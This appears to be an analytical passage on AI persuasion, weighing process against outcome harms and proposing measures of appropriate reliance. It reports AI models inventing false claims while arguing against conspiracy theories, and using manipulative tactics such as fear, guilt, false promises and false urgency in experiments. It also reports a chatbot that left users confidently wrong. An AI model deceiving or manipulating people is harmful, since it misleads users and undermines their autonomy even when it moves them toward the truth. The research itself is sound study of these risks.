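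An "outcome harm" is the damage that results from persuasion, and a "process harm" is the damage to someone's autonomy from being manipulated. Manipulation causes a process harm even if it fails or happens to lead to a good decision. Honest persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still cause an outcome harm. For example, someone may be persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

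When the GPT-4o model without safeguards argued against the theories in the conspiracy experiments, 11.8% of its claims were false. A person who gave up a false theory because of an invented fact would have a better Brier score, but she would also have a new false belief and be no better at evaluating the next theory. This case is difficult for anyone who looks only at outcomes, because the AI brought her closer to the truth but, judged by its method, still wronged her.

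El-Sayed and colleagues give several practical reasons to concentrate on methods rather than outcomes. People agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than on which outcomes are bad. Advice to count calories, for instance, may help one user but endanger another who is underweight. Developers can examine what a model writes before they release the model, whereas outcomes have many causes and may appear much later. Long conversations also allow an AI to influence people in steps too small to notice. Finally, El-Sayed and colleagues argue that manipulation makes bad decisions more likely, so preventing it should also prevent many bad outcomes.

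One argument for judging outcomes is that they are what people ultimately suffer. A clumsy attempt to make someone feel guilty may do no damage if she laughs at it. The EU's AI Act takes roughly this view. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it prohibits subliminal techniques and exploiting vulnerabilities only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

Their experiments with Gemini 3 Pro tested whether manipulative techniques predict how much people are influenced. They used another AI to search the public policy conversations for eight such techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. Gemini used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when given only a persuasive goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they influenced on public policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated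 with less persuasion, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on people's surroundings were associated with more.

These correlations don't show what each technique does, because the model may have turned to fear or guilt when people resisted. The random comparison between the two sets of instructions is better evidence, and it counts against the assumption that more manipulation means more influence. The researchers couldn't ethically cause serious harm, so they measured influence instead, by recording whether people moved in the intended direction. Such movement isn't necessarily harmful, since neither side of a policy debate is simply correct. Manipulation might also leave people with worse reasons for their views without moving them any further.

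Lists of techniques also miss some harmful methods. The ordinary chatbot in the number game used no threats, guilt or false promises, and nobody intended to trick its users, yet they ended up confident and wrong. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that definitions based on an intention to trick people handle such cases poorly, because an AI might manipulate people without anyone meaning it to. An assessment of an AI's methods therefore has to cover which evidence it selects, as well as its tone and the truth of each sentence.

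For factual questions, outcomes should probably count for more, because researchers can check whether people ended up closer to the truth. For questions of value, the method of persuasion has to count for more. Supporters and opponents of a carbon tax won't agree on which way a chatbot should move people, but both can object if it invents a quotation or hides the main argument against its position.

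### Whether people check what an AI tells them

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, think research on persuasion relies too heavily on measures of short-term attitude change. Attitude change doesn't show whether someone evaluated the AI's arguments or deferred to a machine that seemed to know everything. They want researchers to measure whether people verify, defer to or critically evaluate what an AI tells them, for example by recording whether people look things up.

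This is a good objection even when the AI is right. Suppose two people give up a false conspiracy theory after the same conversation, one because she checked the evidence and the other because she trusts chatbots. Their Brier scores improve equally, but the second person would probably have accepted the theory if the chatbot had promoted it. Experiments by Costello and colleagues support this worry, since people who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions.

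Wardle and colleagues also worry that people who resist an AI's arguments may leave with stronger false beliefs or a lasting distrust of chatbots. In transcripts from an earlier study in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories, some participants grew angry, and one complained about talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses". The quotations show that participants were frustrated, but not that their false beliefs became stronger. Researchers could test this by comparing the share of people who moved away from the truth after the conversation with the share who did so in a control group.

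They also argue, less convincingly, that a randomised experiment can't control the treatment, because the AI writes a different conversation for every participant. Such an experiment can't easily show which part of a conversation changed someone's mind, but it can measure the average effect of giving people a chatbot with particular instructions, which is often what a developer or regulator needs to know.

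Counting how often people check an AI's answers has a weakness of its own, because someone who checks everything wastes time on answers that were right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) suggests a better approach, which is to look separately at cases where the chatbot is right and cases where it is wrong. When its first answer was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more, or said they were more familiar with them, were less likely to reach the correct answer. Researchers can combine the two kinds of case in one measure:

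appropriate reliance = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Someone who accepts 95% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones scores only 5 points, although she will look well informed as long as the chatbot is right.
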